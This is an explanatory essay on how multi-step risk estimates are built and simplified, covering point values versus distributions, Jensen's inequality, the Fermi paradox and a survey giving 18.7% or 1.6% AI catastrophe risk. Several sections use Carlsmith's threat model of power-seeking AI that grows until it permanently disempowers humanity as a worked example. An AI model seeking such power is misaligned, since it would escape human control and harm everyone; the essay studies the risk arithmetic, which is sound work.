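# Sensitivity and simplification of multi-step catastrophe risk estimates

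## What is a multi-step risk estimate, and how do people simplify one?

A multi-step risk estimate is a probability of catastrophe that an analyst calculates by listing the events that must all happen for it to occur, assigning each a probability, and multiplying those probabilities together. The method suits disasters that have happened rarely or never, because their frequency can't be estimated from historical records. It developed in nuclear and aerospace engineering. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, name the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as its first large-scale use for a complex engineered system. Astronomers multiply a similar series of factors to estimate how many other civilisations the galaxy might hold, and researchers now apply the method to catastrophes from artificial intelligence (AI).

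Each event in the sequence is a step. The model's inputs are numbers, usually the probability of each step given the earlier ones. A full model has many inputs, most of them uncertain and some of them related, so people often use a reduced version. Its answer may differ from the full model's, and the size and direction of the error depend on what the analyst left out.

### Chains and trees

For three steps A, B and C, the probability that all of them occur is

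P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Here "given" means assuming that the earlier steps have occurred. Suppose a storm has a 10% chance of cutting the power to a plant this year. The backup generator fails to start 1% of the time in ordinary weather, but 5% of the time in such a storm, because the water that brings down the lines may also flood the generator. If the power is cut and the generator fails, the crew has a 20% chance of failing to restore power in time. The probability of all three failures is 10% × 5% × 20% = 0.1%, or one in a thousand. An analyst who used the ordinary-weather figure for the generator would get one in five thousand. The formula is exact whether or not the steps influence one another, as long as each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps.

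Engineers draw these relations as trees. A fault tree starts from the unwanted event and works back to its causes through logic gates. Under an AND gate every cause must occur, so the probabilities multiply as in the chain. Under an OR gate any one cause is enough, so P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). The subtraction avoids counting the overlap twice. Two independent events of 10% each give 1% under an AND gate and 19% under an OR gate.

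An event tree runs forward from an initiating event and branches wherever a safety system or an operator may succeed or fail. Each path through the tree is one chain, and the analyst adds up the probabilities of the paths that end in disaster. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sketches an event tree that begins with the release of an AI model able to write highly convincing phishing schemes. The branches ask whether someone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attack compromises critical infrastructure. Analysts often use a fault tree to work out the failure probability at a branch of an event tree.

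### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used a chain of six steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) to estimate how likely it is that, by 2070, AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended will cause an existential catastrophe. He defines this loosely as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. These systems beat the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand reasonably accurately what they would gain from having power over people.

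| Step, by 2070 | Value, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and financially feasible | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them exist | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek unintended power are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage (say, over $1 trillion in all) | 65% | 13.5% |
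| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the product to about 5%. His grounds for the six values vary a good deal. The first value rests on his own forecast of AI progress, which draws on several investigations at Open Philanthropy. At step 2 he leaves 20% for the possibility that collections of specialised systems, none of them a planner in the relevant sense, perform most of the tasks. The 65% at step 4 is conditional on strong incentives and flawed systems that look attractive, which he thinks make a damaging failure much more likely than it would otherwise be. He does not go higher because he expects smaller failures to come first and serve as warnings. He admits that he has not thought very much about step 6.

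Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for routes that skip a step, for instance if someone built such systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. In tree terms, the six steps form one AND chain, and these other routes are OR branches that the chain leaves out. If the six inputs are right, the product is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. Carlsmith published the report in April 2021. In a May 2022 note, he put his total at more than 10% but gave no new values for the separate steps, so this section uses the 5% as a worked example with known inputs, not as his later opinion.

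### Chance and missing knowledge

An engineer can be uncertain about a new valve design in two ways. Nobody can predict whether the valve will stick on a particular day, and nobody knows whether valves of this design stick once in a hundred uses or once in a thousand. Testing will narrow down the rate, but it will not remove the randomness from one use to the next. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) call the randomness of events aleatory uncertainty and the lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. (A PRA is a probabilistic risk assessment, the engineers' name for a model of this kind.) NASA's work on rockets uses the same terms, and *Characterizing Epistemic Uncertainty for Launch Vehicle Designs* emphasizes the lack of knowledge about vehicles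 with systems that have never flown.

Drouin and colleagues divide missing knowledge into doubt about the value of an input, doubt about how to represent some part of the plant when no approach is clearly the best, and doubt about contributors to risk that the model omits. The first is input uncertainty. The other two amount to structural uncertainty, or doubt about which steps and links the model should contain. Putting a range of values on the existing inputs cannot express structural uncertainty.

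The distinction between events and inputs also matters for dependence. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* describes two valves of similar design and manufacture on redundant lines, with the same workload in the same environment. They fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The analyst can easily account for this in the chain formula by entering a higher probability for the second failure given the first.

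Dependence between uncertain inputs is harder to see. Suppose an analyst thinks P(A) is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, and thinks the same of P(B given A). Each input averages 40%, and multiplying the averages gives 16%, which is right only if the two inputs are unrelated. If one unknown fact determines both inputs, so that they are both 20% or both 60%, the probability that both steps happen is the average of 4% and 36%, which is 20%. If a high value of one input always goes with a low value of the other, the probability is 12%. The second input is conditional on A in all three cases, so conditioning on A doesn't account for this dependence. The results differ because the analyst's uncertainty about one input is related differently to the uncertainty about the other in each case. Engineers call such a relationship a state-of-knowledge correlation.

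A forecaster who wants to give only single numbers can, in principle, account for this. If the two inputs are either both high or both low, A occurring is evidence that they are high, so the correct single figure for B given A is 20% ÷ 40% = 50% instead of 40%. This adjustment is easy to miss. One hazard Carlsmith lists for his own method is that people may not properly imagine what they would believe if the earlier premises turned out true.

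### Single numbers, averages and simulation

An analyst can give an input as a point value, such as 40%, or as a distribution, which assigns a weight to each of several possible values, as in "20% or 60%, equally likely". To turn a distribution or a set of expert answers into one number, the analyst must choose which kind of average to use. This choice matters most when the values differ by large factors.

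Suppose three equally credible experts put the probability of a step at 0.1%, 10% and 40%. The combined estimate depends on how their answers are averaged. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is 16.7%. For a single event, this is the overall probability given uncertainty about which expert is right. If each expert were right in 1,000 of 3,000 cases, the event would occur in 1 + 100 + 400 = 501 of them. The median is the middle value, 10%, and it would stay at 10% even if the lowest expert had said one in a billion. The third method uses odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not occur, so 10% becomes 1 to 9. To get the geometric mean of odds, the analyst multiplies the three odds, takes the cube root and converts the result back to a probability, which gives 4.0%. The 0.1% answer barely affects the arithmetic mean but greatly lowers the geometric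 mean of odds.

When every input in a long chain has a distribution, there are too many combinations to work through by hand. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value for each input, multiplies the values, records the product and repeats this thousands of times. One draw for a six-step chain might be 50%, 90%, 30%, 70%, 20% and 95%, which multiply to 1.8%. The next might be 80%, 85%, 60%, 75%, 60% and 95%, giving 17.4%. The recorded products form a distribution for the overall probability, with its own mean and median.

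Touzet and colleagues suggest the technique for AI because hard data are scarce and a spread of values can express expert judgement that would be lost in a single number. But it does not supply the missing correlations. If the program draws each input separately, it treats them as unrelated and will seldom draw six low or six high values at once. Carlsmith tried sampling in a rough model of his chain and found that it narrowed the range of results somewhat but did not capture some of the correlations.

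### What people simplify, and why

Fixing an input means holding it at a point value while the others vary or stay as they were. Carlsmith fixes all six inputs to get his 5%. When the total is simply the product of the inputs, an error in one fixed input changes the total in the same proportion. Carlsmith's total would have been 2.6% if he had put step 3 at 20% instead of 40%, and 10.3% if he had put it at 80%. An analyst can also rescale the inputs together, for example by multiplying all of them, or all their odds, by a common factor to represent a more or less worried observer. Small changes then compound, so cutting each of Carlsmith's values by a tenth lowers the total to 2.7%. The remaining kind of simplification merges, splits or drops steps. Carlsmith's three-step version of his own argument also comes to about 5%, though some critics suspect that a long list of steps lowers an estimate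 simply because it is long.

People simplify these estimates largely because detailed ones take so much work. Every input needs evidence, and every pair of inputs may need a judgement about how the two are related. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five inputs has ten such pairs and a model with ten has forty-five. Carlsmith's model, with six inputs, would have fifteen. In nuclear work, Drouin and colleagues accept that limited resources may lead analysts to leave out contributors to risk such as fires started by earthquakes. Data can also be scarce. A new plant has no operating history, so its analysts may have to borrow failure rates from generic databases. Data for AI are scarcer still, and several experts at the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper doubted that extra detail was worth adding with so little evidence to support it. Dividing a model into many steps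 can also make its estimate seem more accurate than it is.

The US nuclear standard that Drouin and colleagues explain has three categories that differ in how much analysts may simplify the inputs. The lowest allows point estimates with a rough range or a verbal account of the uncertainty. The middle one requires means and probability distributions for the events that contribute significantly to the risk, and the highest requires them for every basic event in the model.

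Simple models have the advantage that other people can check them. Carlsmith gives numbers partly so that readers can say where they disagree, and he invites anyone with a different forecast of AI progress to replace his 65%. Recalculating the total then takes a few seconds. Readers may also have to simplify two estimates in order to compare them. Jackson and colleagues observe that when groups model the same scenario with different structures, their results are hard to compare. One remedy is to merge steps until both models contain the same ones, although each model then loses some detail.

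After simplifying, an analyst can run a sensitivity check by rerunning the model with changed inputs or a changed structure to see whether the conclusion holds. If varying one input widely hardly changes the result, an error in that input may matter little, though Jackson and colleagues add that such stability does not guarantee that the model represents the real risk. Carlsmith's total, however, ranged from about 0.1% with low values for the steps to about 40% with high ones, and his central estimate varied between roughly 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

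Whether a spread like that matters depends on the conclusion the estimate is meant to support. A nuclear operator compares the estimated frequency of core damage with a fixed guideline and wants to know whether any reasonable change of assumptions would move the estimate past it. Carlsmith sets no such threshold. His range is far too wide to support a claim that the risk is close to 5%. Someone who would act on any risk above 0.05% could disregard the spread, since even the low end is about twice that, but for someone whose threshold is 1%, the choice of inputs determines whether to act.

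## Does replacing an uncertain input with a single value change the answer?

Carlsmith multiplied six single numbers to get his 5% estimate, although he was unsure of all six. Whether using single numbers distorts an estimate depends on which number the analyst picks for each input and what the model is used to calculate. If the analyst wants the probability of one chain of events and the inputs are independent, using the mean of each input's distribution gives exactly the same answer as using the full distributions. Using medians or best guesses can make the answer many times too low, or too high. For some outputs, such as the chance of at least one disaster in fifty years, even means give the wrong answer.

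### Why means can stand in for distributions

In the earlier example, two unrelated inputs are each equally likely to be 20% or 60%. The four equally likely combinations have products of 4%, 12%, 12% and 36%, which average 16%, the same as multiplying the inputs' averages, 40% × 40%.

This works for any numbers. Call the two inputs X and Y, and write E[X] for the mean of X. Look first at the cases in which X has some particular value x. Since Y is unrelated to X, the mean of Y in those cases is still E[Y], so the mean of the product is x × E[Y]. Averaging over all the values that X can take gives

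E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y].

The same argument applies to a third input that is unrelated to the first two, with XY treated as a single input. The result therefore holds for a chain of any length, whatever the shapes of the distributions.

It also holds for OR branches. If two independent events have probabilities a and b, the probability that at least one happens is a + b − ab. The mean of a sum is always the sum of the means, and the product ab follows the rule above. If a and b are each equally likely to be 20% or 60%, the four combinations give 36%, 68%, 68% and 84%, which average 64%. Setting both to their mean of 40% also gives 64%.

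A whole fault tree or event tree is built from such sums and products. Fixing unrelated inputs at their means leaves the mean of the total unchanged if the total is linear in each input, meaning that it changes along a straight line when one input varies and the others are held fixed. An input can appear on several paths of an event tree without breaking this condition. The condition fails if an input is multiplied by itself, as when the same uncertain failure rate is used for two identical pumps that must both fail, which makes their failure probabilities perfectly correlated.

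Deng (2018), in *Sampling Size Issue in PRA Uncertainty Analysis*, applies the result to nuclear plants. Analysts list the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to damage the reactor core, and add up their frequencies. Each cut set's frequency is a product, so the total is approximately a sum of products, and mean inputs give the mean core damage frequency if the events are unrelated. This is convenient because the US regulator's guidance is to compare mean values with the acceptance guidelines.

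Replacing uncertain inputs with single values narrows or removes the spread of possible risks. In the two-input example, the full model gives risks between 4% and 36%. If the analyst fixes one input at 40%, the possible results are 8% and 24%, and if she fixes both, the only result is 16%. Someone deciding how much to pay for protection against a single event can use the 16% alone. But a regulator who wants to be 95% confident that the risk is below 30% needs the spread, because there is one chance in four that the risk is 36%.

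### Medians, modes and best guesses

People who fill in a model with single "best guesses" often don't say whether each one is the mean, the median or the mode (the most likely value). All three are the same in a symmetric distribution with one peak, but they can be far apart in a skewed one. The product-of-means result applies only to means.

Engineers often describe uncertain failure rates with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. Most of the values are low, with a long tail of high ones. The width is usually given as an error factor, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. Two NASA analysts, Collier and Reistle (2024), in *Accounting for Point Estimate Uncertainty in Space Systems Reliability & Risk Analysis*, use an event with a mean probability of 10% and an error factor of 5 as their standard example. Its median is 6.2% and its mode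 2.4%. In a chain of three unrelated steps that all have this distribution, the choice of point value has a large effect:

| Value used for every input | One step | All three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Median | 6.2% | 1 in 4,200 |
| Mode | 2.4% | 1 in 74,000 |

The gap grows with every step, and with six steps the medians give a result about 18 times too low. For lognormal inputs, the product of the medians is the median of the product, so the risk here is as likely to be above 1 in 4,200 as below it. But the overall probability of the event is the mean, which is 1 in 1,000.

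Skew can also put the mean below the most likely value. Suppose an analyst thinks a step is 95% likely, but leaves a one-in-five chance that she has misunderstood the situation and the right figure is 20%. The mean is 80%. For six unrelated steps like this one, multiplying her most likely values gives 73.5%, while multiplying the means gives 26.2%. Best guesses near 100% are prone to this error because the true value can be much lower but only slightly higher.

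### Jensen's inequality

If the output isn't linear in an input, then even the mean may be the wrong value to use. Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the error. Let g be the function that turns the input X into the output. If the graph of g curves upward, like the graph of x², then

E[g(X)] ≥ g(E[X]),

so the mean output is at least as high as the output at the mean input. If the graph curves downward, the inequality is reversed. The two sides are equal when X is certain or when g is a straight line over the range of X.

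If a straight line joins two points on a curve that bends upward, the midpoint of the line lies above the curve. The height of that midpoint is the average of the two outputs, so the average output is higher than the output at the average input. When two inputs are always equal, their product is a square, and squaring gives a curve of this kind. This is why the product of the pair that was either both 20% or both 60% averaged 20%, not the 16% that comes from squaring the average input of 40%.

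Division produces a curve of this kind. Collier and Reistle take two unrelated events, both with a mean of 0.10 and an error factor of 5, and divide one by the other. The ratio of the means is 1, but the mean of the ratio is 2.60, by formula and in a simulation with 20,000 draws. A very small denominator makes the ratio huge, and draws with large denominators can't offset this. Quotients are rare in fault trees, as Collier and Reistle note, but can enter a model when someone calculates a conditional probability by dividing one uncertain frequency by another.

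Replacing an uncertain failure rate with its mean can overstate the mean chance of failure, depending on how long the component must run. If a component fails at a rate of λ per hour, the chance that it fails within T hours is 1 − e^(−λT). As λT grows, this chance rises almost in a straight line at first, then flattens as it approaches 100%. Deng's example is an emergency diesel generator with an uncertain failure rate that averages 8 failures per 10,000 hours. For a 24-hour run, the mean chance of failure is 1.89%, and the point estimate, calculated from the mean rate, is 1.90%, a negligible difference. For a 2,500-hour run, or about fifteen weeks, the mean is 75% and the point estimate is 86%. In Collier and Reistle's simulations, too, the point estimate is close to the mean for short operating times, exceeds it as the operating time grows, and meets it again once failure is nearly certain.

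### The same unknown risk, year after year

Catastrophe risks often build up over time in the same way. Suppose a disaster has a constant annual probability that is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, with a mean of 5.05%. The table compares two estimates of the chance of at least one disaster. The first averages the chances calculated from 0.1% and 10%, and the second uses 5.05% as the annual probability.

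| Period | Averaged over both rates | Annual risk fixed at 5.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.05% | 5.05% |
| 10 years | 33.1% | 40.4% |
| 50 years | 52.2% | 92.5% |
| 100 years | 54.8% | 99.4% |

The chance of a disaster within fifty years is 4.9% if the lower rate is right and 99.5% if the higher one is, for an average of 52.2%. Calculating the chance from the mean rate instead makes a disaster appear nearly certain.

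Using 5.05% every year is an error because the chain formula requires the probability of each step *given the earlier ones*, and here the steps are years survived. The figure is correct for the first year. But ten years without a disaster are much more likely at the low rate than at the high one, so after such a decade the weight on the low rate should rise from 50% to 74%, and the risk for the following year should fall to 2.7%. After fifty years without a disaster, it should be 0.15%.

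*On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) used this effect to explain why people discount delayed rewards as though the danger of losing them fell with time. A constant but unknown hazard looks, on average, like a falling one. If the hazard rate has an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + kt), while a rate known to be k would give e^(−kt). With k at 5% a year, the chance of surviving fifty years is 29% instead of 8%. Other distributions with the same mean give different survival curves, as *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) illustrates, so the mean rate alone doesn't determine the long-run risk.

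The low end of the distribution matters most over long periods. In the example, almost all the chance of surviving fifty years comes from the possibility that the annual risk is 0.1%. *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (Weitzman, 1998) applies the same mathematics to interest rates. The present value of a distant benefit shrinks to almost nothing at the higher rates, so the lowest rate accounts for almost all of its expected value.

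*Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras, 2019) describes the likelihood of nuclear war as highly uncertain. Rendall argues that analysts and governments should stress its long-term inevitability instead of its low probability in the short run. His argument survives uncertainty about the rate, since any constant annual risk above zero makes war certain eventually, but the uncertainty affects how long that takes. With the annual risk fixed at 5.05%, the chance of war passes 50% in the fourteenth year. Averaging over the two rates in the example delays that to about the thirty-third year, and if the true rate is 0.1%, it takes nearly 700 years. A warning to people alive today therefore depends heavily on how much weight the low rates deserve.

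### The empty galaxy

The Fermi paradox has the same structure, with stars in place of years. The galaxy has so many stars that other civilisations seem bound to exist, yet astronomers have found no sign of any. The expectation usually rests on the Drake equation,

N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L,

where N is the expected number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. The seven inputs are the number of stars that form each year, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets per system with planets, the fraction of those planets that develop life, the fraction of living planets that develop intelligence, the fraction of intelligent civilisations that are detectable, and the number of years for which they stay so. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) sums up the usual procedure as multiplying the best estimates together.

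*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that replacing uncertain inputs with single values creates the paradox. It starts with a toy example in which nine inputs multiply to give the probability that a civilisation arises at a given star. Each input is known only to lie between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. The mean of each is 0.1, so the means multiply to one in a billion. With that single value, a galaxy of 100 billion stars has an expected 100 civilisations and a 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ chance of having none. When Sandberg and colleagues drew the nine inputs at random instead, 21.45% of the simulated galaxies had none.

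The expected number of civilisations is 100 in both versions, as the product-of-means result requires, but the spread around that number differs. N is below 9 in about half of the draws and below 1 in about a quarter. It exceeds 100 in only 18% of them, but some of those values are large enough to bring the mean up to 100.

If the expected number of civilisations in the galaxy is N, the chance that the galaxy is empty is approximately e^(−N). That is 90% when N is 0.1, 37% when N is 1, and 0.7% when N is 5. For larger N the chance is already close to zero and can't fall much further, so a draw of N = 1,000 can offset many low draws in the average number of civilisations but not in the overall chance of emptiness, which depends almost entirely on how often N is small. Because e^(−N) curves upward, fixing the inputs at their means makes an empty galaxy look less likely than it is, by Jensen's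 inequality.

The effect arises because all the stars share the same unknown inputs. If each star had its own draw of the nine numbers, favorable and unfavorable draws would occur in predictable proportions across the galaxy, and the chance that it was empty would return to 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Likewise, if the annual risk in the earlier example were drawn afresh each year as either 0.1% or 10%, the fifty-year risk really would be 92.5%.

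Sandberg and colleagues then analyzed the real Drake equation in two ways. First, they collected published estimates of each input and recombined them at random. This gave a mean N of 53 million, a median of 100, and a 30% chance that N is below 1, which they use as a close approximation to the chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy. Second, they set a range for each input from their own reading of the science. This gave a mean of 27 million, a median of 0.32, and a 52% chance that N is below 1. Multiplying the means of these seven distributions gives about 28 million, so an analyst using single values could have found the expected number without a simulation, but would have wrongly ruled out the possibility that humanity is alone.

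The 52% depends heavily on f_l, the fraction of habitable planets that develop life. Sandberg and colleagues let the underlying rate at which life begins vary with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, because chemists don't know how the transition happens or how improbable it is. Fixing f_l at its mean of 0.5 and leaving the other six distributions unchanged keeps the expected number of civilisations the same, but lowers the chance that N is below 1 from 52% to about one in eight. A critic can therefore accept all the mathematics and still reject the 52% by claiming to know more about the origin of life. Sandberg and colleagues tried to choose assumptions unfavourable to their conclusion by centring the rate at one origin of life per planet. They also found that, even with every other input at the most optimistic value in the literature, uncertainty about f_l alone leaves a 41%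 chance that N is below 1. The 30% from published estimates does not rely on their distribution for f_l.

A newer model by Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, follows planets through stages from lifeless to "Space Age" and estimates the chance that a signal would have reached Earth in the roughly 65 years that people have been able to receive one. With one plausible set of inputs, the chance of contact within 500 light years is 23%. Lowering the two rates at which intelligent and spacefaring life die out raises their upper bound on that chance to 100%, and then shortening the average Space Age from 1,000 years to 100 lowers it to 43%. Spahn and Teufl conclude that no single set of inputs can answer the question, and they sample eight of the inputs at random. Even when they assume that habitable planets are common, the median chance of contact is below 42%, and it is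 below 6% if life elsewhere typically takes as long to develop as it did on Earth. These medians describe a typical draw, but the overall probability of contact, given all the uncertainty about the inputs, would be the mean of the draws, which may be quite different.

The essay *Dissolving AI Risk* applies the method to AI catastrophe, where the output is the probability of one event rather than a count over billions of stars.

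### When the simulation is at fault

A simulated mean can differ from the point estimate even when the model is perfectly linear. One cause is too few draws. Collier and Reistle sampled their standard event, whose mean they had set at 0.10, and compared the average of the draws with that value:

| Number of draws | Error | Average of the draws |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21.5% | 0.1215 |
| 100 | 8.3% | 0.0917 |
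| 1,000 | 3.0% | 0.0970 |
| 10,000 | 1.4% | 0.0986 |
| 20,000 | 1.0% | 0.0990 |

Here the simulation differs from the correct point estimate because of sampling error. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many. Wider distributions need more draws. Deng calculates that for a lognormal input with an error factor of 10, an analyst needs about 170,000 draws to get a 90% confidence interval no wider than 2% of the mean. With an error factor of 3, about 16,500 are enough. Estimating the 95th percentile to the same precision takes about 237,000 and 54,000 draws, respectively.

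Truncation is harder to notice. A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so sampling programs either reject draws above 1 or cut off the tail and rescale the rest. Collier and Reistle show that the two methods are equivalent and that, with an error factor of 5, both reduce an intended mean of 0.50 to 0.33. (They say truncation removes 24% of the distribution. Those settings imply about 12%, though the 0.33 is correct.) For three independent steps like this, the point estimate is 12.5% and the simulation gives 3.6%.

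More draws won't close that gap, because the program is using a different input from the one the analyst specified. If she believes the mean is 0.50, the simulation is wrong and she needs a distribution that stays between 0 and 1. If she meant to use the truncated curve, the correct point value was 0.33. Collier and Reistle advise against modelling probabilities with distributions that need frequent truncation.

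### Deciding whether a single value will do

Whether an analyst can replace uncertain inputs with single values depends first on which output the decision requires. Single values for unrelated inputs are enough to calculate the mean probability of a single chain. The analyst should generally keep the distributions when the decision requires a percentile, the chance that the risk exceeds a guideline, or the chance of at least one disaster in a century.

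The analyst also has to know what kind of point value she has. An expert's best guess of 5% could be a mean, or it could be the most likely value in a distribution with a mean of 15%. Asking the expert for a low and a high value, with a rough weight for each, is usually enough to find out, and she can then calculate the mean.

An analyst can test whether the output is linear in an input by running the model with that input at a low value, a high value and the midpoint, with all other inputs fixed. If the middle result is not the average of the other two, the relationship is curved. Carlsmith's third step passes this test, with values of 20%, 40% and 60% giving totals of 2.6%, 5.1% and 7.7%. The annual disaster risk fails, because values of 0.1%, 5.05% and 10% give fifty-year risks of 4.9%, 92.5% and 99.5%. The test changes one input at a time, so even if every input passes, replacing correlated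 inputs with single values can give the wrong mean.

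## How did one survey yield both an 18.7% and a 1.6% risk of AI catastrophe?

In 2022 the health economist Alex Bates, who posts online as Froolow, surveyed people interested in AI risk and combined their answers in two ways. When he averaged the answers at each step and then multiplied the averages, he got an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI. When he drew answers at random, multiplied them and then averaged the results, he got 1.6%. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates attributes the lower figure to uncertainty about the inputs, which the first method ignores. But both figures use the geometric mean of odds, so the result depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the multiplication. With the arithmetic mean, both methods give about 9.7%.

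Bates wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker seeking arguments that would change its views on AI. The fund put the risk at 15% if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. It gave 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to change its direction. The essay later won a third prize of $25,000 from Open Philanthropy, whose judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

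### The survey

Bates adapted Carlsmith's steps to the fund's question, removing the 2070 deadline and having respondents assume that AGI is invented instead of estimating how likely that is. Bates also added a step to exclude catastrophes that people cause on purpose, because the fund was asking only about loss of control. The 42 respondents came from the blog Astral Codex Ten and two online forums where people often discuss AI risk. Fourteen described themselves as experts or marginal experts.

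| Step, given the earlier ones | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strong incentives exist to build AGI and use it for real tasks | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| 2. Systems that do what people intend are much harder to build than systems that don't, but that still look attractive to deploy | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| 3. Nobody deliberately gives AGI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity | 62.5% | 69.3% |
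| 4. AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| 5. Its power grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| 6. This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six steps | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Respondents' direct estimates of the total | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Each average in the table is a geometric mean of odds, converted back to a probability. Bates chose it because answers of 99% and 99.99% have nearly the same effect on an arithmetic mean, although the second implies a hundred times smaller chance that the event won't happen. For answers of 50%, 99% and 99.99%, the arithmetic mean is 83.0% and the geometric mean of odds is 99.0%.

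An answer of 100% has infinite odds, so Bates changed answers of 100% to 99% and answers of 0% to 1%, assuming that the respondents meant "almost certain". Other answers stayed the same, so someone who wrote 99.9% counted as more confident than someone who wrote 100%, which Bates acknowledged was inelegant.

The choice of average made a large difference even before the simulation. At a reader's request, Bates multiplied the arithmetic means of the six steps and got 9.74%, about half the 18.7% in the table.

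### The simulation

Bates took the simulation method from Sandberg and colleagues, who had recombined published estimates for the Drake equation. The simulation picks one respondent's answer at random for each of the six questions, then multiplies the six answers to get what Bates calls a synthetic point estimate. Of 5,000 such estimates, about half were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or more. Their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%, and their arithmetic mean was 9.65%.

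Bates explains the low results by noting that a high answer at one step can't make up for a low answer at another. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. Changing one of them to 10% and another to 100% lowers the product to 1.3%. The product is therefore high only if every answer is high.

This explains why most of the products are low, but it doesn't reduce their arithmetic mean, because a few high products offset many low ones. When the computer draws each answer independently, the mean product equals the product of the mean answers, apart from random variation. Bates attributed the small gap between 9.74% and 9.65% to missing survey answers, but 5,000 random draws could easily produce a gap of that size. (Mixing answers from different people also discards any tendency for the same respondents to answer high or low throughout.)

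A two-step example separates the effect of uncertainty from the effect of the choice of average. Suppose half of the respondents put each step at 10% and the other half put it at 90%. The arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds are both 50% for each step, and multiplying the two steps gives 25%. Drawing one answer at random for each step instead gives four equally likely products: 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their arithmetic mean is still 25%, but their geometric mean of odds is 12.5%. The odds are 99 to 1 against in the lowest case and only about 4 to 1 in favour in the highest, so the lowest product lowers the geometric mean more than the highest raises it.

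With answers of 1% and 99% instead, each step still averages 50% and the arithmetic mean of the products is still 25%, but the geometric mean of odds drops to 2.6%. A wider spread of answers can therefore greatly lower the geometric mean of odds without changing the chance that both steps happen.

Bates's survey shows the same pattern:

| Kind of average | Average each step, then multiply | Multiply random draws, then average |
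|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 9.74% | 9.65% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 18.7% | 1.6% |

The essay compares the two figures in the bottom row. If the arithmetic mean is used throughout, simulating the uncertainty gives almost the same result as ignoring it. If the 18.7% is replaced with the 9.74% that arithmetic means give, the remaining sixfold fall to 1.6% comes from summarising the simulated estimates with the geometric mean of odds.

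### Which average is right for a bet?

If each of Bates's simulated estimates is equally likely to be the true risk, the overall probability of catastrophe must be higher than 1.6%. About 5% of the estimates are 50% or higher, and these alone contribute at least 5% × 50% = 2.5% to the overall probability.

Several commenters on the essay argued for the arithmetic mean on similar grounds. One proposed a bet on two coins. The first is fair, and the second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. The player wins $80 if both land heads and loses $20 otherwise. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. The arithmetic mean of these chances is 25%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 9.0%.

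At a 25% chance of winning, the bet is worth $5 on average, and the player should take it. At 9.0%, it appears to lose about $11. Over 200 plays, half with each kind of second coin, the player would on average win 50 and lose 150, for a total gain of $1,000, so the arithmetic mean, 25%, is the right probability to use. It is also the right one to report for a forecaster paid according to the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy based on the squared error, because reporting the true overall probability gives the best expected score.

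A commenter had earlier raised a weaker objection, using the example of a coin that lands heads either 99% or 1% of the time. Taking the geometric mean of the two *probabilities* gives about 10% for heads and about 10% for tails, which don't add up to 100%. Bates replied that the essay takes the geometric mean of *odds*, which gives 50% for each, and changed its wording to make this clear.

The dispute mattered for the contest because the Future Fund had defined its probabilities as betting odds it considered fair. An estimate of 1.6% was well below the fund's 3% example. An estimate of 9.7% was lower than the fund's 15%, but the fund would have considered the change major only if the estimate fell below 7% or rose above 35%.

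Bates only weakly preferred the geometric mean of odds, and agreed that there was a reasonable case for the arithmetic mean. The contest rules allowed entrants to use a different conception of probability from the fund's. Bates also withdrew a footnote that had tried to justify the geometric mean with scoring rules. Bates thought it was more important that any single average hides the shape of the distribution.

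### Rival forecasts or possible risks?

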